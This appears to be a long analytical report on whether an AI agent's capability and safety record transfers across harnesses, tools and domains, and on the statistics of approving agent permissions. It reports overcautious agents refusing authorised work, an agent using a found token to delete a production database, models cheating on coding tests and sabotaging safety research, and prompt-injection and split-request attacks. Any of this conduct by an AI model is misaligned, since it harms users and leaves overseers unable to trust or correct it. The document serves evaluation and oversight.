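An agent's record applies to its model and harness as a pair. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) is weaker evidence for this than it first appears. The researchers gave agents research questions from published machine-learning studies and scored how well they rediscovered the findings. They conclude that a model's capability does not transfer across harnesses, because the stronger GPT-5 did not consistently beat the weaker o4-mini in the open-source harness OpenHands. GPT-5 also overran its 60-minute limit in OpenHands on three tasks out of five, but finished the same tasks in time in OpenAI's Codex.

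That conclusion rests on five tasks with three runs each, and the scores varied widely from run to run. On the main set of 30 tasks, GPT-5 did beat o4-mini inside OpenHands, by 37.9 points to 31.9, and it scored 41.9 in Codex. These results suggest a more modest conclusion, that the stronger model usually keeps its lead while the harness raises or lowers scores.

A later result from ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar interactive puzzles, shows much more clearly how large the shift can be. According to Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in OpenAI's harness and 62.7% in the standard one that the test's organisers use for every company's models. An organisation that moves an agent from its vendor's harness to one it built itself should doubt that the agent's old record still applies, even if the model and the task stay the same.

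### Whether warning signs carry over

Many organisations would be content with an agent that sometimes fails if they could tell when. In *Bayesian Evidence Fusion for Uncertainty Quantification of AI Agents*, Vazhentsev, Mazanov and colleagues (2026) tested whether a failure predictor built in one setting works in another. They used 80 combinations of five models, eight harnesses and 15 environments.

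The predictor starts from the agent's usual success rate and updates it with evidence from the run, such as failed tool calls and the model's own uncertainty. Suppose 80% of runs succeed, and a check fails in 40% of unsuccessful runs but only 10% of successful ones. When the check fails, the odds of success fall from 4:1 to 1:1. In another domain, the same check might fail in 40% of both successful and unsuccessful runs, perhaps because failing tests are a normal part of writing code. A failed check would then not help predict the outcome, but the predictor would still lower the odds of success.

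The researchers measured how well each predictor ranked failed runs above successful ones, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. The results depend on how far the predictor had to travel:

| What changed | Effect on the ranking score |
| --- | --- |
| Model, harness or dataset, within one domain | no average loss for the best simple Bayesian version; a loss of 0.191 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method |
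| Environment, between web and desktop tasks, with the same model | a loss of 0.076 to 0.227, depending on the method |
| Domain, between simulated household tasks and software engineering, with the same model | scores near 0 |

When only the environment changed, the researchers could repair most of the damage with recordings from the new environment that nobody had labelled as successes or failures. They needed labelled runs when the domain changed, but 10 to 15 were enough for the Bayesian predictor to beat the model's raw uncertainty scores.

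The study tested only fairly small open-weight models and one pair of domains. It also measured how well failures can be ranked, not how often they happen. Even so, it gives a practical reason for caution about granting agents wide autonomy. When an organisation extends an agent's autonomy from one domain to another, it may lose its warning system for failures just as the error rate becomes uncertain.

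### What capability data can say about a neighbouring tool

The owner of the coding agent can use public capability data to choose a model, since rankings carry over fairly well, and to rule one out. METR expects benchmarks to be easier than real work in the same domain, so a poor score on a benchmark similar to the work in her sales system would be a good reason to keep approving each update. A good score would be weaker evidence that she can stop approving them.

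How far an owner can rely on a good benchmark score depends on the margin between the error rate it suggests and the rate she can tolerate. Suppose the best available benchmark suggests an error rate of 2%. If the agent makes low-stakes, reversible edits and she can tolerate errors in 20% of them, the true rate could be nine times the benchmark's and the grant of autonomy would still be worthwhile. With her limit of one wrong update in twenty, the grant would lose money if the true rate were three times the benchmark's, so she should try the agent on the sales system before letting it act alone. For a deletion with a limit of one error in 25,000, no benchmark score comes close to being enough. In a note for METR, a main contributor to the time-horizon work similarly writes that some tasks need a success rate above 98% before they are worth automating, and that a 50% horizon is of little use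 for judging those.

The agent's coding record would predict how well it works in a second repository better than how well it works in the sales system, where using a web page changes what the agent has to perceive and how it detects errors. None of this evidence shows whether the agent will respect its limits there, since a capable agent can complete a task by means its owner would have forbidden.

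Sometimes the owner can make using the new tool more like using the old one. If the sales system accepts requests from programs, the agent can update records with code, which it has been writing for three months, without having to read values off a screen. She would still have to test it on customer records, but this would remove the most common source of error in the office tests.

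## Checking whether safe behaviour carries over

Suppose the coding agent passes its tests on the sales system and gets 98% of the updates right. Its owner still doesn't know whether it will refuse, as a safe agent would, if a colleague without clearance asks for every customer's phone number or if a note in a customer's file instructs it to change the bank details. The agent may never have faced such a request in three months of editing code, so even a spotless record there would be little evidence of how it would respond.

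### From refusing in chat to refusing with tools

The easiest evidence to get is the model's reputation for refusing harmful requests, but most of that reputation comes from tests of what it writes in chat. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) checked in *Behavior Beyond Text* whether models that refuse in chat also refuse when they have tools. They wrote 2,304 prompts across finance, healthcare, education and law. The prompts come in matched triples, which present the same request in plain chat, with tools available, and with tools plus the kind of pressure people use to talk models out of their safety training. Half the triples are harmful, or 384 per model. Twenty fixed rules decide whether a tool call is unsafe, for example because it requests protected health data or leaves out a required approval.

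Their main measure, conditioned divergence, looks only at the requests a model refused in chat. If *R* is the set of harmful triples that the model refused in chat, then for tool setting *m*

Δₘ = (number of triples in *R* with an unsafe tool call in setting *m*) / (number of triples in *R*).

For example, a model that refuses 300 requests in chat but makes an unsafe call on 60 of them when given tools has a divergence of 20%. Under ordinary prompting, divergence ranged from 10% to 52% across the five open-weight models. The last column of this table can be calculated from the paper's other figures.

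| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Unsafe call with tools, after refusing in chat | Unsafe call with tools, after not refusing in chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

Every model was less likely to make an unsafe tool call on a request it had refused in chat, and for Llama the risk halved. But Qwen refused three-quarters of the harmful requests in chat and then acted on half of those when it had tools, so its chat behaviour is not a sound basis for granting it autonomy. Command R called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, but this is less reassuring than it looks, because every one of those calls was unsafe and the model often failed to call tools for harmless requests too.

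The wording of the prompts may account for part of the gap, because the tool versions named specific tools and the chat versions did not. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, used the same wording for both. They simulated a bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer and a rule against splitting payments to get round it. In their example, a model asked in chat to move $2,000 refused, citing the limit, but with a transfer tool it sent two payments of $1,000. When the request described the transfer ambiguously, for example as an internal correction, Llama 3.1 broke the limit or tried to in 85% of cases, although it never recommended doing so in chat. Mistral 7B reached 76%, but its chat answers already broke the policy in up to 18% of cases in some kinds of scenario.

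Those effects are large, but they come from small or old models performing a single task, and the effect in newer models looks smaller. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models harmful requests about images, with and without tools for zooming, reading text, tagging objects and running code. The rate of failing to refuse was higher with tools in all 11 models, by 5.7 percentage points on average. It rose from 22.1% to 26.3% in the five proprietary models, and only from 14.6% to 16.8% in GPT-5.4. Failures became more common as the number of tool calls grew. Replacing the zoom tool with a fake one that returned the original picture made almost no difference, which suggests that the tools' output was not the main cause. However, Takehi and colleagues scored written answers, such as instructions for picking a pocket, not harmful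 actions.

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) scored the actions of six models that were at or near the frontier at the start of 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All six sometimes refused in words while making the forbidden tool call in the same run. Changing the operator's instructions shifted the share of runs without a forbidden call by 21 percentage points in the least sensitive model and 57 in the most sensitive. An organisation that rewrites its agent's instructions should therefore doubt the old safety record, even if the model and the tools stay the same.

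In all of these studies, tools made refusals less reliable, but none tested a flagship model of late 2026, so their rates can't be applied to one. The owner should still test which calls her agent attempts, including those her permission system would block, because in Cartagena and Teixeira's tests, blocking forbidden calls did not make the models attempt fewer of them.

### Four benchmarks that rank the same models differently

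Even tests of actions may disagree. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran twelve models on four benchmarks and compared the rankings using Kendall's *W*. To calculate it, one adds up each model's ranks across the benchmarks. If the benchmarks rank the models identically, the totals are as far apart as they can be, and if the rankings have nothing in common, the totals are similar. With *m* benchmarks, *n* models and no ties,

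*W* = 12*S* / (*m*²(*n*³ − *n*)),

where *S* is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total and the average total. *W* is 1 for identical rankings and 0 when every model has the same total. Four unrelated rankings give 0.25 on average. Li and colleagues found 0.10, with *p* = 0.94, meaning that unrelated rankings would show at least that much agreement 94% of the time.

This is weak evidence about transfer between similar tools, because the benchmarks measure different risks. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks that its user requests. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test whether it obeys instructions planted in what it reads. ODCV-Bench tests whether it breaks rules to meet a performance target. Similarly, an employee who never cheats on expenses may still fall for a phishing email, but we couldn't infer from this whether they would be equally honest in another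 branch of the company.

AgentDojo allows a closer test, since it has separate sets of tasks for banking, Slack, travel and office work. Model rankings agreed well across these sets, with pairwise correlations (Kendall's τ) between 0.76 and 0.92. This means that any two sets put roughly nine out of ten pairs of models in the same order. As with capability, a shared ranking does not mean that the failure rates are the same.

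The low *W* may also be partly an artefact. On InjecAgent, ten of the eleven models with complete results tied at zero, so that benchmark gave almost no ranking to compare with the others. The AgentDojo results are also odd. They show attacks succeeding every time against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and make Grok 4.20 the safest model, although it was the least safe on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench. Li and colleagues calculated attack success as one minus AgentDojo's security score. The documentation for one version of the test, Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, describes that score both as whether the agent avoided the attacker's goal and as the attack success rate, which are opposites.

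If the score was already an attack success rate, the column is backwards. This is only a suspicion, but correcting for it would change the result a lot. Recalculating *W* from the published scores, with the standard correction for ties, gives 0.19 with the column as it stands and 0.56 with it reversed. Reversing it would also put Grok 4.20 last on all four benchmarks among the eleven models with complete results. Li and colleagues treat the 100% rates as real, partly because the AgentDojo task sets agree with one another, but they would agree just as well if all were reversed.

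Safety against one risk is a poor guide to safety against another, even in a comparison that doesn't depend on that column. On AgentHarm, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 look about equally safe, with unsafe scores of 4% and 6%. But in the legal tasks of *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), planted instructions succeeded against GPT-5.4 in 58.1% of cases in one harness and 59.1% in another, compared with 9.5% and 12.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. An owner who chose between them by AgentHarm score and then let the agent read strangers' documents could have picked the model that was about five times as easy to hijack. The rates hardly changed between harnesses, so in this case the model mattered much more than the software around it.

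Even within prompt injection, resistance to one kind of attack may not carry over to another. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared standard attacks with ones designed to produce a subtly wrong answer, such as a workshop announcement with the starting time moved from 10 to 11. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained specifically to resist injection, the standard attacks succeeded on 3.2% of language tasks and the subtle ones on 36.7%, with three attempts per task.

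### Safety training that carried over to new tools

The best evidence that safety can carry over between tools comes from *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026), which describes a defence called ReDiR. ReDiR targets attacks that split a harmful goal into harmless-looking steps. For example, a user asks for one function that returns the text of a delete command and another that returns the name of the top-level folder, then asks the agent to run the two together.

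To train the defence, Dai and colleagues first gave the model the whole goal in one plain request and collected answers in which it refused and stopped. They used these as the correct responses when the same goal was split into steps. They then trained a small add-on that compresses the full history into eight vectors before each action and feeds them to the model, whose own weights stay fixed. All 55 training tasks used filesystem tools.

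The tests after training covered eight tool domains that the training had left out, including a database, a terminal and shopping sites. They also included AgentDojo, where the attack is a planted instruction.

| Model | Attack success in eight unseen tool domains, before and after | Attack success on AgentDojo, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59.0% → 6.1% | 20.7% → 13.1% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 41.0% → 0.0% | 17.1% → 11.8% |
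| Gemma-4-E4B | 63.4% → 6.8% | 4.1% → 3.5% |

The highest rate for any model in any unseen domain was 13.3%, and ReDiR caused no unnecessary refusals in 50 harmless tasks. The claim that safety doesn't transfer between tools at all is therefore too strong. But the unseen domains used the same kinds of split-up attack and the same harness as the training tasks. The defence carried over much less well to the different attacks in AgentDojo, where it removed between 15% and 37% of successful attacks, compared with about 90% or more in new tool domains such as databases.

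ReDiR also doesn't show that an agent's good record with files predicts good behaviour elsewhere. Dai and colleagues changed how the agent behaves, whereas an owner who reviews a record only observes it. The results for the unmodified models are more relevant to her, and they varied widely. Attacks on Qwen3.5-9B succeeded 33% of the time with the database and 100% of the time with a file-sharing service. For Ministral-3-8B, the rate was 79% with filesystem tools and 17% with a shop's administration pages. Some of this variation must come from differences between the tasks, but an agent's record with one of those tools would still have been a poor predictor of its behaviour with another. The models were also small, and the method needs access to a model's internals, which customers of a hosted model don't have.

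Together, this and the DTap comparison suggest that an owner should pay more attention to a change in the kind of risk, such as a move from private code to a mailbox, than to a change of tool.

### When a clean record comes from caution

An agent can also keep a clean safety record by refusing work that it should do. *AGENTBOUNDARY* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent has good judgement or is just generally cautious. It includes four versions of each workflow, with the same tools and similar steps. One is ordinary permitted work, one is openly harmful, one looks risky but is authorised, and one looks routine but requires an action that nobody has authorised.

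GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5% of the routine-looking unauthorised actions but completed only 28.7% of the risky-looking authorised tasks. The table gives some other results.

| Model | Risky-looking authorised tasks completed | Routine-looking unauthorised actions blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
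| Qwen3.8-27B Uncensored | 90.2% | 66.4% |

Agents also fail for ordinary reasons, so not every unfinished task was a refusal. The tools were also simulated by another model. Still, GPT-5.5 committed almost no violations, so someone watching only for violations could not have told whether it was checking for authorisation or avoiding anything that looked dangerous.

The difference matters when the agent moves to a job where legitimate work often looks alarming, such as closing staff accounts or testing the company's own security. An overcautious agent would leave much of that work undone. Its owner would probably loosen its instructions, and the safety record built up under the strict ones might no longer apply. For example, the uncensored version of Qwen3.8-27B completes far more of the authorised tasks than the other version, but it also lets through a third of the unauthorised actions.

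Caution doesn't have to reduce usefulness this much. Kimi K3 blocked as many unauthorised actions as GPT-5.5 and completed twice as many authorised tasks. Yang and colleagues also trained a separate model to correct an agent's reasoning before each action. This raised GPT-5.5's completion rate to 57.8% without reducing the share of routine-looking unauthorised actions it blocked. However, GPT-5.5's safety score across all four versions fell from 99.4% to 95.5%. A trial in a new domain should therefore include permitted tasks that look risky as well as forbidden ones that look routine, since an agent that refuses everything would pass a trial with only forbidden tasks.

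### Whether bad conduct spreads further than good

So far, good behaviour has carried over in some cases but not others. Bad behaviour may spread more readily. In the best-known evidence for this, *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which it wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, such as that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, even though the code was the same.

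*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result in a more realistic setting. The researchers taught a model about ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on programming tasks that Anthropic uses to train its own models. The model learned to cheat, which is called reward hacking. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, and when the researchers gave it safety-research code to work on, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs.

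The same paper contains the most direct comparison of how far good and bad conduct spread. Safety training on chat-like prompts made the model behave well in chat, but it continued to misbehave in agentic tasks, even though its bad conduct had spread from coding tests to sabotage. More varied safety training worked. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in the coding tests also worked, because it stopped the cheating from spreading to other behaviour. Good conduct seems to have failed to spread because the training for it was narrow. ReDiR's results in new tool domains are also evidence against a general rule that only bad conduct spreads.

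Nothing obvious about how such training works would make bad conduct spread further than good conduct either. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for its results, so it strengthens a habit more if the habit earns reward in many environments than if it does so in only a few. It can strengthen cheating in this way when many environments contain tests that an agent can fool. But if the environments consistently rewarded an agent for staying within its permissions, training would strengthen that habit too.

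The experiments on emergent misalignment and reward hacking concern training, and an organisation that uses a hosted model doesn't normally train it. They suggest that a model may already have bad tendencies that affect its behaviour across tools when the organisation starts using it, but they don't show that one bad act makes a deployed model behave worse afterwards. That could still happen within a session, because a cheat stays in the agent's context and the agent may treat it as an example to follow. If a grant of autonomy covers several tools, it is therefore prudent to start a new session after the agent cheats with any of them.

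### Should one failure narrow many grants?

These findings support narrowing many of an agent's grants after one failure but widening few after one success. The same model acts under all of the grants, so a failure under one may reveal a tendency that could cause harm under the others. A success may mean only that nothing tempted or misled the agent that day. Leaving a dangerous grant in place can also do far more harm than narrowing a safe one.

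A success reveals less than a failure, partly because of arithmetic. Suppose an agent either respects its limits, breaking them on one task in 1,000, or disregards them, breaking them on one in 20. A single violation multiplies the odds that it disregards them by 50. A clean task multiplies those odds by about 0.95, so it takes around 78 clean tasks to cancel out one violation. This imbalance would exist even if bad conduct never spread from one domain to another. The calculation assumes that each clean task gave the agent an opportunity to break its limits. A task without that opportunity is no evidence either way, and most routine coding tasks probably don't provide one.

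The claim that a failure counts against every grant is weaker, because whether it holds depends on what caused the failure. If an agent misreads a number on a web page, that casts doubt on its other screen-based work but not on its database queries. If it obeys an instruction planted in a document, that casts doubt on every grant that lets it read strangers' text, and Gong and colleagues' results suggest that patching the one attack would not remove that doubt. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a token it had found in an unrelated file. The same thing could happen outside hosting services, so this failure counts against any grant that leaves credentials where the agent can get them.

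Sometimes a failure reflects the instructions more than the agent. Betley and colleagues' security-class experiment suggests that the same act can have very different implications depending on what the model thought the request allowed. If an operator told an agent to get the tests to pass by any means and it deleted the failing ones, the operator should correct the instruction before drawing conclusions about the agent's other work.

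Copies of an agent that share a model can differ in their instructions and in what they have read, so they are not all equally suspect when one misbehaves. If an agent misbehaves after reading a particular file or another agent's work, the organisation has good reason to look first at the agents that read the same material, and to restart them without it, before restricting every agent on the same model.

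The claim about costs holds only for some actions. After an agent knowingly bypasses a restriction, it makes sense to suspend its permission to delete any production data, because one more deletion could cost $50,000. But if a bad edit costs $10 to revert, suspending edits in 50 repositories will probably cost more in lost time than the errors would. It will also send people many more approval requests, which they may not read.

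Although successes should widen few grants, they can support a wider one when the risk stays the same. If an agent has worked well for months in a repository where outside contributors post text, and sometimes planted instructions, that is useful evidence about how it will behave in a similar repository. It is also some evidence about a ticketing system that strangers can write to, since the agent has already faced that kind of attack. It is little evidence about whether the agent will give customers' phone numbers to a colleague who isn't entitled to them. To test that, the coding agent's owner would have to send it such requests on the sales system, preferably with invented customers.

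## Counting the evidence each scope needs

If the owner sends her agent such requests and it handles them all correctly, she still has to decide how many are enough. Ten may be too few, because an agent that fails one time in five would still handle ten requests without a failure about 11% of the time.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose an agent fails on each run with the same probability *p*, and no run affects another. The chance of *n* clean runs in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For high values of *p* this chance is below 5%, and the owner can reject those values because the clean record would have required too much luck. The highest value she can't reject solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

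*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. It is close to 3/*n* once there are a few dozen runs, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The bound is the highest rate consistent with the record at that confidence level, and the true rate may be much lower.

The same formula gives the number of clean runs an owner needs for a given limit. Three of these limits come from earlier examples.

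| Highest tolerable failure rate | Clean runs needed | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 14 | edits that cost $10 to revert |
| 5% | 59 | updates to customer records |
| 1% | 299 | |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | |
| 1 in 25,000 | about 75,000 | deletions that cost $50,000 when wrong |

An agent can make 14 edits in a morning, but hardly any organisation will ever watch one make 75,000 deletions.

Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) ask whether testing could show that software is as reliable as passenger aircraft are required to be. The requirement, which does not cover software faults, is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. They show that if an observer starts with no opinion about a program and it runs for *t* hours without failing, the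 odds are even that it will run for another *t* hours without failing. To have even odds of a billion failure-free hours, such an observer would first have to see the program run for a billion hours without failing.

*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the clean-run bound to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars driving non-stop about 12.5 years. The paper concluded that test-driving alone could not establish this before release. Waymo's driverless cars have since covered 271 million miles, according to *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026), but largely as working taxis, after the release decision that the evidence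 was meant to inform.

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a system-safety mailing list, objects that Kalra and Paddock consider only a car's mileage, although nobody would build a car without precautions that justify some confidence beforehand. The objection is fair, and agents also come with their vendors' tests. But when the target is strict, most of the confidence in meeting it has to be there beforehand. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, someone who wants a median time to failure of a million hours, but can test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe in the million before testing starts.

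### Ten approvals, and counters that reset

Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, apply the clean-run bound to agents' permissions. Their company sells software that tracks approvals separately for each type of action on each resource. They criticise the common rule of trusting an agent after ten clean approvals, because its failure rate could still be as high as 25.9%. They propose maximum failure rates of 10% for documentation and tests (requiring 29 clean runs), 5% for ordinary shell commands (59 runs) and 2% for merging code (149 runs). For 13 types of action, including deployments and destructive commands, they would not accept any record as sufficient.

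In their system a rejection sets the count back to zero. They calculate that an agent with a true failure rate of 5% would need 392 approvals on average to reach 59 in a row, and they present this as the cost of the rule. It also shows a flaw. An agent that fails 5% of the time will eventually reach 59, and so will one that fails 10% of the time, after about 5,000 approvals. The 95% confidence applies to one record of fixed length, and an owner who waits for a good streak in a long history doesn't have it. (For good agents the cost is lower than the 392 suggests. One that fails 1% of the time would need about 81 approvals.)

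It is better to decide in advance how many runs to check and how many failures to allow. To show a failure rate below 1%, an owner needs 299 runs with no failures, 473 with one or 628 with two. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes a similar plan, in which an organisation collects a fixed number of expert-checked answers, right or wrong, and only then chooses which answers the AI may release without review. The method caps the probability of choosing a rule that exceeds the organisation's error limit.

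### What splitting costs

If an agent has 3,000 clean runs under one grant, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 0.1%. If the organisation divides the same work evenly among 30 scopes and judges each on its own record, each scope has 100 runs and a bound of about 3%. Lowering the bound to 1% in every scope would take 299 clean runs per scope, or 8,970 in total.

Even that allows a 5% chance of error in each scope. If all 30 true rates were just above the limit, the organisation would have about a 79% chance of wrongly approving at least one scope. Most scopes are presumably not so close to the limit. To keep the overall chance to 5% even in this worst case, the organisation would need 637 clean runs per scope, or 19,110 in total.

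The pooled bound of 0.1% applies to the agent's average failure rate, weighted by how much work it did in each scope. The bound remains valid if the rates differ, because unequal rates with the same average only make a clean record less likely. An agent could be perfect in 29 scopes, fail 3% of the time in the thirtieth, and still average 0.1%. If a failure does about the same damage everywhere and the mix of work doesn't change, the owner's expected loss depends only on the average, and separate records don't improve her estimate of it. But if the thirtieth scope contains the production database, the average hides the rate that matters most to her. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety violations out of their overall reliability score because an average can similarly hide rare catastrophes.

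Driving data show the effect of splitting evidence by area. Waymo (2026) reports that over 220 million miles in five areas, its cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had. In Atlanta alone, its cars drove 5.4 million miles with no such crashes, and human drivers would have had about 1.2. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 30% chance of having none. Crashes with any injury are more common, and for those the Atlanta data alone show a statistically significant reduction of 86%. The Atlanta data are therefore enough to support claims about common failures in the city, but claims about rare ones have to rely on data from other cities.

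### Counting a neighbour's runs at a discount

An owner doesn't have to choose between ignoring a neighbouring scope's record and counting it in full. She can count each run from the neighbour as a fraction *w* of a run, where *w* is between 0 and 1. With *n* clean runs in the new scope and *n*₀ in the old one, the bound becomes

1 − 0.05^(1/(*n* + *wn*₀)).

Statisticians call this approach the power prior, which Ibrahim and Chen introduced in 2000 to use historical data in a new study. *The scale transformed power prior for use with historical data* (2021) explains that a weight of 0 discards the old data and a weight of 1 counts them equally with the new. The name comes from raising the likelihood of the old data to the power *w*. For a clean record that likelihood is (1 − *p*)^*n*₀, and raising it to the power *w* gives the likelihood of *wn*₀ clean runs. *A basket trial design based on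 power priors* (2023) uses the method in trials that test one treatment on several groups of patients, with each group borrowing data from all the others. An agent's neighbouring scopes are much like these groups.

Suppose the agent has 3,000 clean runs in the old scope and 50 in the new one.

| Weight *w* | Runs counted | Upper bound on the failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50 | 5.8% |
| 0.01 | 80 | 3.7% |
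| 0.1 | 350 | 0.85% |
| 1 | 3,050 | 0.1% |

People who disagree about how finely to scope largely disagree about *w*. Someone who wants a fresh record for every repository treats *w* as close to 0, and someone who wants one grant for all of them treats it as close to 1. The weight also depends on the kind of failure. A coding record may deserve a fairly high weight in predicting ordinary mistakes in a similar repository, but almost none in predicting whether the agent will obey instructions planted in a mailbox.

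People who disagree about *w* may still agree on the grant. With these two records, an owner whose limit is 5% needs a *w* of only 0.003, and after nine more clean runs would need none. For a limit of 1 in 25,000, no value of *w* is enough. The disagreement matters for limits between these two, such as 1%, which requires a *w* of 0.083, and 0.1%, which requires 0.98.

### Estimating the weight

The owner shouldn't choose *w* after seeing which value gives her the bound she wants. Ideally she would measure how similar the two scopes are, but Littlewood and Strigini looked for such a measure for software products and concluded that none existed. They had no principled way to say, for example, how similar an automatic landing system is to a fly-by-wire system.

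A hierarchical model avoids the need to measure similarity directly. It treats each scope's failure rate as a draw from a common distribution with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, and estimates both from the scopes in which the agent has already worked. If the rates follow a beta distribution, a standard choice for probabilities, then knowing *m* and *s* is worth

*m*(1 − *m*)/*s*² − 1

runs in a new scope, with failures at the average rate.

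If the average failure rate is 1% and the scopes' rates have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the old record counts as 98 runs. With a standard deviation of 0.2 points, it counts as about 2,470. For 3,000 old runs, these are weights of about 0.03 and 0.8. After 50 clean runs in the new scope, the upper bound would be about 2.0% with the lower weight and 1.3% with the higher one, compared with 5.8% without borrowing. The bound stays above 1% even with the higher weight because the owner borrows the old scopes' failures along with their successes.

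In this model, a longer old record gives better estimates of *m* and *s* but doesn't make the new scope more like the old ones. With another 30,000 old runs, the whole old record would still be worth 98 in the first case, so *w* would fall as the record grew. According to *ANPP* (2024), Chen and Ibrahim formally related the weight to the variance of a hierarchical model in 2006.

The number of scopes matters as well as the number of runs. An agent's 3,000 runs in one repository provide no information about how much its failure rate varies between repositories. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for a comparable case, a development method that has worked on all *n* projects so far. If nothing else is known about the method, the chance that it works on the next project is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). By the same reasoning, an agent that has been reliable in all three scopes where it was tried has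 an 80% chance of being reliable in a fourth, and after 30 out of 30 the chance for the next scope is 97%. An owner who hopes to justify a broad grant should therefore spread her trial runs over several scopes and record the scope of each run, even if she plans to issue a single grant.

With only two scopes, the data can't determine the weight. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) shows that when statisticians estimate the weight together with the other unknowns, the estimate converges on 0 as two conflicting records grow, but doesn't converge on 1 even if the records agree. The result is exact for normally distributed data and approximate for pass/fail data. When there are no failures in any scope, the data also provide little information about how much the failure rates differ, so the estimate depends heavily on the model's assumptions.

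When the agent has worked in several scopes, the evidence from each can have its own weight. *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data* (2026) describes a method that estimates a separate weight for each source and links the weights through a hierarchical model.

### When runs are not independent

Three thousand runs under the same instructions, on similar tasks, may amount to far fewer independent tests. Vazhentsev and colleagues show, for an agent's uncertainty scores, that treating *K* observations with correlation *ρ* as independent overstates the evidence by a factor of 1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*. Survey statisticians use the same factor for people sampled in clusters. If the 3,000 runs came in batches of 100 similar tasks, with a correlation of 0.1 within each batch, the factor would be 10.9. The record would be worth about 275 independent runs, and the bound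 would rise from 0.1% to 1.1%. This correction is rough. It also greatly reduces the evidence for narrow scopes, since a scope with just one of those batches would have the equivalent of about nine independent runs.

Even a well-supported upper bound on the failure rate per action can allow a high chance of failure over a long period. Taneja and Weber calculate that an agent with a 0.5% failure rate per action has a 99.3% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 unattended actions.

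How quickly the risk accumulates also depends on what the agent keeps between attempts. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of whether an agent can complete a dangerous multi-step task. In one example, the agent has failed all ten attempts at each of four steps. If every failure in deployment sends it back to the beginning, this record is enough to certify, with 97.5% confidence, that its chance of completing the task within 169 attempts is at most 1%. If it keeps its progress after a failure, the same record is enough to certify that limit for only 10 attempts. Letting an agent keep files, credentials or memory between sessions may therefore require much more evidence than making it start each session afresh.

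### Records made under supervision

Taneja and Weber warn that a record of approved actions may be evidence about the reviewer instead of the agent. If the reviewer catches every bad proposal and each rejection counts as a failure, the record still measures the agent fairly well. But any bad proposals the reviewer approves are recorded as clean runs.

If the reviewer catches a fraction *c* of bad proposals, the record bounds *cp*, so the bound on the failure rate *p* is larger by a factor of 1/*c*. Suppose reviewers caught only 13.6% of bad proposals, which was the refusal rate in Anthropic's test. Then 299 clean approvals would bound the failure rate at about 7%, not 1%, and the owner would need about 2,200 to get back to 1%. She would do better to have someone examine a smaller sample carefully.

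Self-driving tests face the same difficulty, since a trained driver is usually ready to take over. Kalra and Paddock note that developers can analyse an intervention afterwards to work out what the car would have done without it. Similarly, an agent's owner should log what the agent proposed before anyone corrected it. The log still doesn't show how the agent behaves when no approval is required. To learn that, she has to let it act alone on something easy to undo and check the results.

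### Hazards, attackers and tests

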